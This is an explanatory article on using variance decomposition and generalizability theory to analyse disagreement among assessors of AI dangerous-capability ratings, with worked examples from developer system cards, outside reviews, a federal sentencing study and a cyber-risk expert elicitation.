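# Variance decomposition of disagreement in AI dangerous capability assessments

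## What a dangerous capability rating is and who gives it

A dangerous capability rating is a judgement of how much an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. AI developers, nonprofit evaluators, government institutes and panels of specialists all give such ratings, and they often disagree about the same model. Variance decomposition is a family of statistical methods for dividing this disagreement by source. One assessor may rate every model as more dangerous than others do. Another may agree with the rest on average but differ widely on one model or one kind of weapon. Some of the disagreement would disappear or reverse if the same people rated the models again a month later.

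An "assessor" is any person, panel or organisation that gives a rating. A "case" is what they rate, usually one model in one area of risk.

### From test results to a rating

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves the term "dangerous capability" for a skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm, and ties it to a particular actor and a particular outcome. A model that explains uranium enrichment gives a novice almost no help, because it does not supply centrifuges, but it may help a state with a civilian nuclear programme a good deal. Two assessors who have different actors in mind can therefore rate the same model differently without either being wrong.

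Dangerous capability is usually measured as uplift, which is how much access to a model raises an actor's chance of success or the harm the actor can cause. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, describes human uplift studies, which compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial. The results depend heavily on the task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step work. Both studies measure people's performance. To turn those measurements into a rating, someone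 still has to decide how much it matters that people can write better protocols if the laboratory work stays as hard as before.

Developers make that decision using capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which their own safety frameworks require stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among the large developers, describes three methods that testers commonly use. They compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test for a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, or simulate a long stretch of an attack with and without the model. Analysts then combine the results with expert judgement.

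For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how the company rated the model against two chemical and biological thresholds. In a system card, a developer reports a model's test results, its safeguards and the reasoning behind its release. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce, world-leading specialists whose absence is now the main barrier to novel weapons.

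On the automated tests for CB-1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. But when asked to design DNA fragments that evade commercial screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and it needed to do so for all ten to reach even the "low concern" mark. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1 and conservatively treated it as having done so.

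The CB-2 verdict relied more on human judgement. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also recorded tenfold errors of scale and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said it was somewhat uncertain about its judgement on chemical and biological risks.

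No calculation leads from those scores to that verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote of the same process for the next model, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He agreed with Anthropic that the newer model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers publish which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.

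A rating can also be a probability. A panel of experts might read the test results and estimate the chance that five novices, given the model for six months, would complete a certain attack. Suppose they estimate 35% with the model and 20% without it, which implies an uplift of 15 percentage points. Probabilities show the size of a disagreement, which a verdict can hide or exaggerate. If the threshold is 50%, assessors at 5% and 45% would both report "below the threshold", while assessors at 49% and 51% would report different verdicts.

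Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such numbers from people. If it is done badly, it gives a misleading picture of what the assessors believe. Capability elicitation, despite the similar name, is the prompting, tooling or training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic, for instance, ran some of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards because refusals would have lowered the scores. Bad capability elicitation gives every assessor a misleading test result.

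### The assessors

Lab staff's ratings have the most direct consequences, because the developer decides whether to release the model. Lab staff also produce most of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and it has surveyed its own employees for some ratings.

Outside evaluators work with whatever access the lab grants. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and on background from its own earlier work. It then ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, cited by CSIS, found that frontier models had passed expert baselines on a range of biology and chemistry tests by 2025, and that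 the length of the cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling every few months.

Expert panels judge matters that no benchmark covers, and they are often small. Outside reviewers estimated in *Review of the CB risk determination* that the human evaluations behind the CB-2 verdict may have involved fewer than ten experts, with just three on chemical weapons.

AI models now serve as raters too. Most often they grade other models' answers, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether anyone compared the automated grader with human graders or another automated one. Sometimes they review a whole argument, as in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

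An organisation may give a single verdict even when its staff disagree. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a conclusion about Anthropic's research speed that "most" of the METR staff on the project shared, so some may not have agreed.

### The same evidence, or separate evidence

Three chemistry experts worked with Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. Two judged its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, a description that matches 3 on the uplift scale. The third gave it 0, the score for a model that adds nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. These are dangerous capability ratings, and a three-point gap on a five-value scale looks like a severe disagreement.

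The gap between the three experts' scores may not be a disagreement. As Anthropic explains, each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the three had not read the same thing. One may have asked better questions or picked a scenario the model happened to know more about. The model may also have given one of them worse answers by chance. An expert who saw a colleague's transcript might have agreed with the colleague's score. With only one rating per transcript, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the experts and how much from differences between the transcripts.

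Differences between assessors isolate judgement only when the assessors rate the same evidence. Anthropic came closer to this in another exercise for the same system card. Five teams of biologists and AI specialists wrote plans for protecting a crop against an engineered pathogen, and the same graders scored every team. In this design, agreement between graders, which McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report, is evidence about the graders themselves.

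Much of the published disagreement about AI models falls between these two situations. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on evidence that partly overlapped with Anthropic's. Comparisons across developers are harder still, since each company rates its own models with its own mix of tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks, meaning closed questions with automatic grading, made up around 40% of biological testing at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. If one company reports lower risk than another, the difference may come from the models, the tests or the people interpreting the results.

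When evaluators use separate evidence, their disagreement cannot be attributed to judgement alone. It still matters to anyone choosing an evaluator, because it shows how much the rating could change with a different choice.

### Three kinds of noise

The vocabulary for dividing up judgement comes from *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. System noise is all the unwanted variation between ratings of the same case. A small example, again with invented numbers, shows its parts. Three assessors read the same files on two models and estimate, for each model, the chance that a group of novices would carry out a certain attack with its help.

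| Assessor | Model X | Model Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab team | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Outside evaluator | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Expert panel | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Average | 25% | 35% | 30% |

Across the same two cases, the assessors' averages range from 20% for the lab team to 40% for the panel, with the evaluator in between. This spread between the assessors' averages is level noise.

Level noise explains only part of the disagreement in the table. The panel's average is 10 points above the overall average, so if it differed from the other assessors only in general severity, it would have put X at 35% and Y at 45%. Instead it put X at 45% and Y at 35%, so it disagrees with the other two about which model is worse. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after allowing for the differences between models and between assessors' averages.

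The panel's reversal could be stable pattern noise, which has a lasting cause. For example, one member might be a virologist who noticed something in X's transcripts that the others missed, and who would notice it again. Or it could be occasion noise, which is variation in one assessor's rating of one case when nothing relevant has changed. For example, the panel might have discussed X late on a Friday, just after reading about an attack in the news. The table can't show which it was, because each assessor rated each model only once. If the panel read the same files some weeks later and again rated X well above Y, a lasting cause would be more likely. If it gave X something like 35% and Y 45%, the reversal was probably occasion noise.

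### What noise leaves out

Suppose instead that all three assessors had given 30% for both models, and that the true chance was 60%. There would be no system noise, but every rating would be 30 points too low. This shared error is called bias. Variance decomposition cannot detect it, because comparing assessors with one another reveals only noise. Detecting bias requires comparing their ratings with the truth, which is rarely available for these questions because checking a forecast would mean staging a real attack.

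Shared evidence makes this problem worse, because a mistake in it can mislead everyone who relies on it. The outside reviewers of the CB-2 verdict, who had only the public evidence, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the threshold. But they doubted one of the tests behind the verdict, a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had a two-hour budget for tool calls, access to a graphics processor and one million tokens of text, worth about $50 at list prices. The reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times more resources, and suspected that the model could have done better. If they are right, the published score is too low, and agreement among people who rely on it does little to confirm the verdict.

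Assessors can disagree without either being mistaken, because they may hold different values. Two assessors may both think there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. One calls that "below", and the other wants the stronger safeguards anyway, because a missed danger seems to her far worse than a false alarm. Assessors may also disagree because they are using different definitions. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons ahead of the August report, so verdicts under the old and new wording may be about different things. A statistical analysis will count these differences as noise unless someone has first made sure that the assessors are rating the same thing on the same scale.

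### Why the split matters

Each component of the disagreement needs a different remedy. If level noise is the largest, assessors can agree on scores for a few reference cases, or an analyst can adjust for how severe each assessor is known to be. Stable pattern noise can be reduced by adding assessors or by having them discuss the cases they disagree on, since one of them may know something the others do not. Averaging two ratings of the same case by the same expert reduces occasion noise, but it does not correct a permanent tendency to rate high. An organisation that asks its one trusted specialist to double-check a rating may be reducing only the smallest component.

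These distinctions matter most near a threshold. Anthropic's policy sets one for AI research that speeds itself up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as follows. A model crosses the line when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had read the private version of the report, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read its later and fuller assessment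 of Anthropic and concluded that the models had already crossed the line.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the later assessment put the speed-up at roughly 2, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. METR also noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to "multiple plausible interpretations". Because the range extends well to either side of the threshold, two readers who differ modestly in severity can reach opposite verdicts.

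Developers sometimes act before they are sure of a rating, which makes the rating matter less. Anthropic describes its decision to switch on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as precautionary, and it restricted some biology research uses of Mythos 5.1 even though it had rated the model below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes formalizing this practice by adding warning levels between the existing thresholds. This would lower the stakes of each threshold but give assessors more thresholds to disagree about.

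## How disagreement is split into components

Researchers can measure level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise when several assessors rate the same cases more than once. The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Robert Brennan developed in a 2001 textbook. The theory was first used in educational testing, where examiners wanted to know how much a mark depended on the pupil and how much on the questions or the marker. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), its main result in that field is that pupils' scores depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get. In capability assessment, AI models take the place of pupils and assessors take the place of markers.

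### A rating as a sum

The theory treats every rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = grand mean + case effect + assessor effect + assessor-by-case effect + occasion error

The invented table below shows three assessors' estimates of the percentage chance that a group of novices would carry out a certain attack using each of four models. Every assessor rates every model (a crossed design) and does so twice, some weeks apart, from the same files.

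| Assessor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab team | 13, 9 | 13, 17 | 35, 31 | 35, 39 | 24 |
| Outside evaluator | 17, 21 | 25, 17 | 36, 40 | 42, 42 | 30 |
| Expert panel | 15, 15 | 37, 41 | 34, 34 | 58, 54 | 36 |
| Average | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 30 |

The panel's first rating of Model 2, 37, can be split into the grand mean and four components. The grand mean is 30. Ratings of Model 2 average 25, so its case effect is −5. The panel's ratings average 36, so its assessor effect is +6. These add up to 31, but the panel's two ratings of Model 2 average 39, so the assessor-by-case effect is +8. The first rating was 2 points below that average, so its occasion error is −2.

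Each kind of effect has a variance, and a letter for each keeps the formulas short:

- C is the case variance, the variance of the case effects.
- L is level noise, the variance of the assessor effects.
- S is stable pattern noise, the variance of the assessor-by-case effects.
- O is occasion noise, the variance of the occasion errors.

If the effects are independent, the variance of a single rating is C + L + S + O. Pattern noise is S + O, and system noise is L + S + O.

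Ratings that an assessor makes in one sitting may not be independent. An assessor who is gloomy that day may rate every model higher, and a study with only one sitting would count this as level noise. The table shows no sign of this effect, since each assessor's average was the same in both sittings.

### From mean squares to components

Analysts usually estimate the four variances from mean squares, which measure how spread out a set of averages is. The assessors' averages are 24, 30 and 36, so they deviate from the grand mean by −6, 0 and +6. The squared deviations add up to 72. Each average covers eight ratings, so the sum of squares is 8 × 72 = 576. Three averages have two degrees of freedom, because the third deviation follows from the other two, so the mean square is 576 / 2 = 288.

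This 288 combines level noise with other variation. Even three equally severe assessors would have different averages over four models, because each reacts differently to particular models and varies from day to day. The last column below gives the combination of variance components that each mean square estimates.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
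| Cases | 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 | O + 2S + 6C |
| Assessors | 576 | 2 | 288 | O + 2S + 8L |
| Assessor-by-case | 528 | 6 | 88 | O + 2S |
| Repeat ratings | 96 | 12 | 8 | O |

The multipliers count ratings: two for each assessor on each model, six for each model and eight for each assessor. The rest is subtraction, starting from the bottom row:

- O = 8
- S = (88 − 8) / 2 = 40
- L = (288 − 88) / 8 = 25
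- C = (1,000 − 88) / 6 = 152

System noise is therefore 73, of which stable pattern noise makes up 55%, level noise 34% and occasion noise 11%. Their standard deviations are 6.3, 5.0 and 2.8 percentage points, the same unit as the ratings.

### Why one rating each is not enough

If the assessors had stopped after their first ratings, those twelve numbers would give an assessor-by-case mean square of 48, which estimates S + O. The estimates of level noise and case variance would hardly change, at 24 and 151, but there would be no way to divide the 48 between stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

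The same problem affects AI benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that one graded answer per question can't show whether a model is unusually strong on that question or made a lucky guess.

Repeat ratings help only if the assessor judges the case afresh. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein observe in *Noise* (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*) that people who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer. When an assessor does this, the estimate of O is too small and the missing part is counted in S.

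### Noise and total error

All of this compares assessors with one another. Kahneman and his co-authors connect noise to accuracy with what they call the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The book measures each kind of noise as a standard deviation, so the equation squares each one. L, S and O are already variances, so the right-hand side becomes bias² + L + S + O when written with them.

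The equation comes from writing each error as the average error (the bias) plus a remainder. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, twice the bias times the remainder, which averages to zero because the remainders do. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman called the result "completely trivial" and also extremely important.

Suppose the true chances in the example were 10 points higher than the average rating for every model. The mean squared error would be 100 + 73 = 173. Halving the bias would reduce it to 98, and removing all the noise would reduce it to 100. The noise can be removed without learning the true chances.

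The equation applies only when a true value exists, even if nobody knows it. Hai-Jew notes that the book therefore excludes evaluative judgements from the equation. The chance that novices complete an attack has a true value in principle. Assessors' judgements about whether that chance is acceptable can also be noisy, but there is no true value against which to measure their error.

### Agreement on the number and agreement on the order

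The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in ratings that comes from the cases. It is also the correlation to expect between two assessors, which gives an easy way to derive it. If two assessors drawn at random rate the same model, their ratings have only the case effect in common, so their covariance is C. Each rating has variance C + L + S + O. Dividing one by the other gives the ICC for absolute agreement:

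C / (C + L + S + O) = 152 / 225 = 0.68

If only the order of the models matters, level noise drops out, because an assessor who adds 6 points to every model ranks them just as before. The ICC for ranking only is:

C / (C + S + O) = 152 / 200 = 0.76

A lab that wants to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs the ICC for absolute agreement. The ranking version is enough for deciding which of the four models to test first. If a published ICC doesn't specify the version, it could be either, and the ranking version will be higher.

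Neither version detects a mistake that every assessor makes. If all assessors overrate models that write long, confident answers, the error raises C and therefore both coefficients. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built such a mistake into simulated data in which language models graded 120 short written requests and favoured the longer ones. The case variance was 1.09 for the simulated models and 0.87 for simulated human graders, but part of the models' case variance reflected only the length of the requests.

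### Kappa and alpha

Assessors often give verdicts instead of numbers, and researchers then usually report Cohen's kappa. It compares how often two assessors agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two assessors each judge whether 20 models are above a threshold. One flags ten models, and the other flags only four of those ten. They agree on 14 models, or 70%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.4. If both instead flag ten models but have only seven in common, agreement, chance agreement and kappa are all the same as before. In the first case, the assessors differ only in how readily they flag a model, which is a difference of level. In the second, they flag equally readily but differ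 about which models to flag, so the disagreement is all pattern noise. The two cases call for different remedies even though they have the same kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it allows any number of assessors, missing ratings, and ratings that are categories, ranks or numbers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it still gives one figure for all the disagreement. Weighted kappa, which counts a gap of three grades as worse than a gap of one, has the same limitation. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that weighted kappa with quadratic weights is in effect an estimate of the ICC.

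A high alpha can also show only that a grader agrees with itself across runs. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of one model with one prompt had alphas of 0.91 to 0.94. After counting differences between models and between prompts as error, Kishore estimated the reliability of a single run at 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute scores.

### Predicting the error of a panel

The calculations so far make up a generalizability study. A decision study takes the estimated components and predicts how well some other design would work. If *a* assessors each rate a case *r* times, the variance of the error in their average is:

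L / a + S / a + O / (a × r)

Adding assessors shrinks all three terms, but adding repeat ratings shrinks only the last. The table applies the formula to the invented components, with six ratings of each model in every row.

| Design | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assessors, once each | 12.2 | 3.5 points |
| 3 assessors, twice each | 23.0 | 4.8 points |
| 2 assessors, three times each | 33.8 | 5.8 points |
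| 1 assessor, six times | 66.3 | 8.1 points |

Even with unlimited ratings of a model, a single assessor would still have an error variance of 65 (L + S). The formula omits bias shared by all assessors because adding more assessors does not average it out.

The L / a term disappears for ranking only if the same assessors rate every model. When each company rates its own models, level noise enters the comparison between companies in full, and an ICC for ranking from a crossed study will overstate the reliability of that comparison.

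The formula also assumes that the assessors represent a wider pool of possible assessors. A lab that always uses the same three experts could instead treat their views as the standard, in which case their average stable pattern counts as signal. Kishore shows that, with three simulated models as graders, this choice raises reliability for ranking from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure is valid only for those three graders' judgments.

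Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, ran a decision study on real AI data, though it examined AI models' preferences rather than their dangerous capabilities. Hung asked models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five question formats. The coefficient for the consistency of a model's ranking of the outcomes across formats was 0.35. Hung estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

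### The study of federal judges

The standard demonstration of noise comes from American criminal courts. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 federal judges in autumn 1979 for *Sentence Decisionmaking* and based their main analysis on 208 of them. Each judge sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders, half of them bank robbers and half fraudsters. The judges learned seven facts about each offender, such as age, criminal record and the amount of money involved. The average prison term was seven years.

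For prison time, the published mean squares are 3,316 for cases, 116 for judges and 12 for their interaction, in squared years. With one sentence per judge per case, level noise has a variance of (116 − 12) / 16, or 6.5, and a standard deviation of about 2.5 years. Pattern noise has a variance of 12 and a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. Pattern noise makes up nearly two thirds of the system noise variance, so the judges' disagreements about particular offenders added more noise than differences in their general severity. The ICC is about 0.46 for absolute agreement and 0.57 for ranking.

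*Noise* reports an average difference of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges in the study, which is less than the components suggest. System noise has a standard deviation of about 4.3 years, so the average difference would be 4.9 years if sentences followed a bell curve. A few extremely long sentences probably explain the gap, since they raise the variance much more than the average difference. In one case in the book, the average sentence was 1.1 years and one judge gave 15 years.

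Every sentence in Clancy and colleagues' study already included noise from the day on which the judge gave it, although they thought their figures probably understated the disparity because they had not measured how a judge's sentences change over time. This occasion noise is mostly within pattern noise, and the study could not separate it.

The sentencing study came close to showing that some of the pattern noise was stable. The researchers tested whether judges reacted differently to particular facts. Differences over the type of crime accounted for 11.7% of all the variance in prison time, and differences over the criminal record for 4.8%. Sixteen cases allow fifteen independent contrasts, so if the judge-by-case interaction's 34% share had been pure occasion noise, each contrast would have accounted for about 2.3%. The share for type of crime was far above that, but the shares for the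 offender's age, role and plea were all below it, so there is no sign that judges had lasting differences over those three facts. A study of AI assessors could run the same test with features of the models or the risks, even if no assessor rated anything twice.

### Common pitfalls

Most capability assessments have few assessors, which affects level noise the most. In the invented example, the estimate of 25 is based on three averages and has a rough 95% interval from zero to about 1,400. The data are therefore compatible with assessors who are equally severe or whose averages differ by dozens of points. Kishore found the same problem with three simulated models as graders, estimating the variance in their severity at 0.077 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Learning how much assessors differ in general would require more assessors, because more cases would only improve the estimates for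 the same three.

Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. If the three averages had been 28, 30 and 32, the assessor mean square would have been 32, and the estimate of level noise would have been (32 − 88) / 8 = −7. The usual remedy is to report zero. Hung does this and lists every component for which it did so, because a negative estimate means the design could not distinguish the component from noise, and the true value may well be above zero.

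The ICC depends on which cases the researchers choose. If the four models had been much more alike, with a case variance of 20 instead of 152, the ICC for absolute agreement would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.22, even though the assessors disagreed by the same number of points. Adding an old, clearly harmless model would raise the ICC. Clancy and colleagues deliberately used extremes, such as thefts of under $1,000 and over $100,000, so their judges' ICCs would probably have been lower for similar crimes. The variance components, expressed in percentage points or years, are safer to compare between studies than the ICC.

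The names of the components can mislead. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) used "system noise" for the spread of all the labels people gave to AI test questions, which includes real differences between questions. One of their two measures of pattern noise has the same flaw. As they point out, it gives 0.49 when everyone agrees that the same 60 sentences out of 100 are plausible. Their replacement measures how much the disagreement varies from question to question, so it would be zero if people disagreed equally about every question. Neither measure of pattern noise is comparable with S + O.

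Many capability ratings are ordinal, like the 0 to 4 uplift score that Anthropic's biologists used. Their grades are ordered, but the step from 0 to 1 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4. Analysis of variance treats the steps as equal. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible when the scale has five or more roughly evenly spaced grades. It is riskier when many ratings sit at the top or bottom of the scale, where assessors can disagree in only one direction. The main alternative is a model that estimates where each assessor draws the lines between grades.

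When assessors give probabilities, the split depends on whether the analyst uses the percentages or their log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose one assessor gives three models 1%, 10% and 50%, and another gives each model twice the odds, or about 2%, 18% and 67%. In percentage points the gaps are 1, 8 and 17, so the assessors seem to disagree more about some models than others, and part of the difference counts as pattern noise. In log-odds the gap is 0.69 for every model, so all of it counts as level noise.

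In the judges' data, the split depended heavily on the scale. When sentences were measured in years of prison, general differences between judges accounted for 21% of the variance and interactions for 34%. Clancy and colleagues also combined prison, supervision and fines into a severity index based on each judge's own view of how harsh such sentences are. On that index, general differences accounted for 65% and interactions for 15%.

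Measuring disagreement in percentage points suits decisions in which harm rises in proportion to probability. Log-odds suit small probabilities, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% may be the whole dispute, but they give that difference as much weight as the one between 40% and 87%. Log-odds are also undefined at 0% and 100%. Replacing an assessor's 0% with 0.1% or 0.01% is an arbitrary choice that can change the result, so it is worth running the analysis on both scales and with more than one replacement value.

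## A worked split of published cyber risk estimates

Splitting disagreement into components requires each assessor's rating of each case. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that studies of AI risk rarely publish these ratings. One exception is *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help criminals make malware, and published every estimate they used. These are actual ratings of dangerous capabilities, although the models were hypothetical.

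### What the experts estimated

In the scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to break into a company in the S&P 500. The experts estimated the chance that the group succeeds at one step of the attack, making malware, assuming that the phishing has worked and that the group can use the model without restrictions. They started from a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in an earlier study for a group with no model.

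Murray and colleagues described each model by its performance on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises in which the player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They picked five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, so each case in this study is a stated capability level. In late 2024 tests, the leading models could reliably solve most tasks that had taken the fastest human teams up to about 32 minutes, so four of the five cases described models more capable than any tested.

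The experts met online for two hours, split into two groups. Murray et al. put experts from the same organisation in different groups and included members from the public and private sectors in each. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise it. This procedure follows the IDEA protocol, which uses discussion to share evidence without requiring consensus.

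Nine experts took part. Two left after the first hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others who had misread the question. The table shows the estimates of the remaining five, in percent, before and after discussion.

| Expert | It Has Begun (7 min) | Network Tools (42 min) | Unbreakable (123 min) | Just Another Pickle Jail (244 min) | Frog WAF (330 min) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
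| 1 (Group A) | 30, 28 | 55, 45 | 40, 40 | 55, 60 | 65, 70 | 49.0, 48.6 |
| 3 (Group A) | 35, 28 | 35, 35 | 30, 32 | 40, 55 | 70, 70 | 42.0, 44.0 |
| 4 (Group A) | 27, 28 | 42, 45 | 50, 45 | 60, 60 | 75, 75 | 50.8, 50.6 |
| 5 (Group B) | 25, 25.5 | 27, 27 | 30, 30 | 35, 33 | 37, 38 | 30.8, 30.7 |
| 7 (Group B) | 25.5, 25.5 | 30, 28 | 30, 30 | 32, 33 | 38, 38 | 31.1, 30.9 |
| Average | 28.5, 27.0 | 37.8, 36.0 | 36.0, 35.4 | 44.4, 48.2 | 57.0, 58.2 | 40.7, 41.0 |

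### The variance components

Murray and colleagues averaged the estimates but did not split their variance. The split below is an original calculation from their table, with tasks as cases, experts as assessors, and a separate analysis for each round.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square, round one | Mean square, round two | Component, round one | Component, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
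| Tasks | 4 | 573 | 750 | 102 | 140 |
| Experts | 4 | 453 | 459 | 78 | 81 |
| Residual | 16 | 63 | 52 | 63 | 52 |

The components again come from subtracting mean squares. Each expert gave five estimates, so level noise in round one is (453 − 63) / 5 = 78 squared percentage points. The residual is the pattern noise, which can't be divided further because each expert gave only one estimate per task in each round.

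System noise is therefore 141 in round one and 133 in round two, and level noise makes up 55% and then 61% of it. The standard deviation of level noise is about 9 percentage points in both rounds, while that of pattern noise falls from 7.9 to 7.2. In log-odds, the level noise shares are 57% and 63%. The scale matters little here because every estimate lies between 25% and 75%, where log-odds rise almost in proportion to percentages.

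The ICC for absolute agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.51 after discussion, and the ICC for ranking rose from 0.62 to 0.73. Most of the improvement came from the experts distinguishing more sharply between the tasks, since the noise hardly fell.

Both ICCs may be too high. The experts always saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that this had inclined them to raise their estimate each time. A steady rise from the first task to the last accounts for 88% of the sum of squares between tasks in round one and 93% in round two. The experts may have been responding to the tasks' difficulty or to their order. Showing the tasks in random order could separate these effects.

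The estimate of level noise is also very imprecise, because it rests on five averages. A standard approximation, set out in SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, gives a rough 95% interval of 20 to 740 for the round-one figure of 78, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 to 27 percentage points. Even this interval assumes that the experts' averages follow a bell curve, but two are at 31% and the other three are between 42% and 51%. Ionan, Polley and colleagues (2014) tested this approximation and two alternatives on simulated data in *Comparison of confidence interval methods for an intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC)*. None of them worked well when there were few assessors and the data were far from a bell curve.

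### Two groups with rival rationales

The two clusters are the two discussion groups. In round one, Group A's estimates averaged 47.3% and Group B's 31.0%. In round two, after discussion, the averages were 47.7% and 30.8%. Group membership accounts for 88% of the between-expert sum of squares in round one and 94% in round two. Lorenz and Fritz report an average gap of 16.6 points after discussion, but their comparison seems to include the two experts who left early.

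Chance could have produced this division. There are ten ways to split five people into groups of three and two, so even if the groups had no influence on their members, a random split would put the two lowest raters in the group of two one time in ten.

But the groups gave different reasons for their estimates. Group A argued that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Its members also thought the harder tasks came close to real malware development. Expert 3 said the Java program in Frog WAF was realistic enough for a Fortune 500 company to be running it.

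Group B saw the exercises as isolated puzzles. They argued that real malware development is messier because it involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively. Expert 5 admitted they could not solve Just Another Pickle Jail within four hours, but still estimated only 35% because they thought building tools around a model is hard.

The two groups agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about what that meant for a real attack. Murray and colleagues point out that more exercises of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. They recommend measuring more directly how the model's capabilities affect real attacks, for example with an uplift study.

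All the experts started from 25%, and their estimates stayed close to it on the easiest task. After discussion, the groups were 2.5 points apart on that task and 34 points apart on Frog WAF. This disagreement adds to both components, because the average gap counts as level noise and the widening across tasks counts as pattern noise. Differences between the groups on particular tasks account for 51% of the residual sum of squares in round one and 91% in round two.

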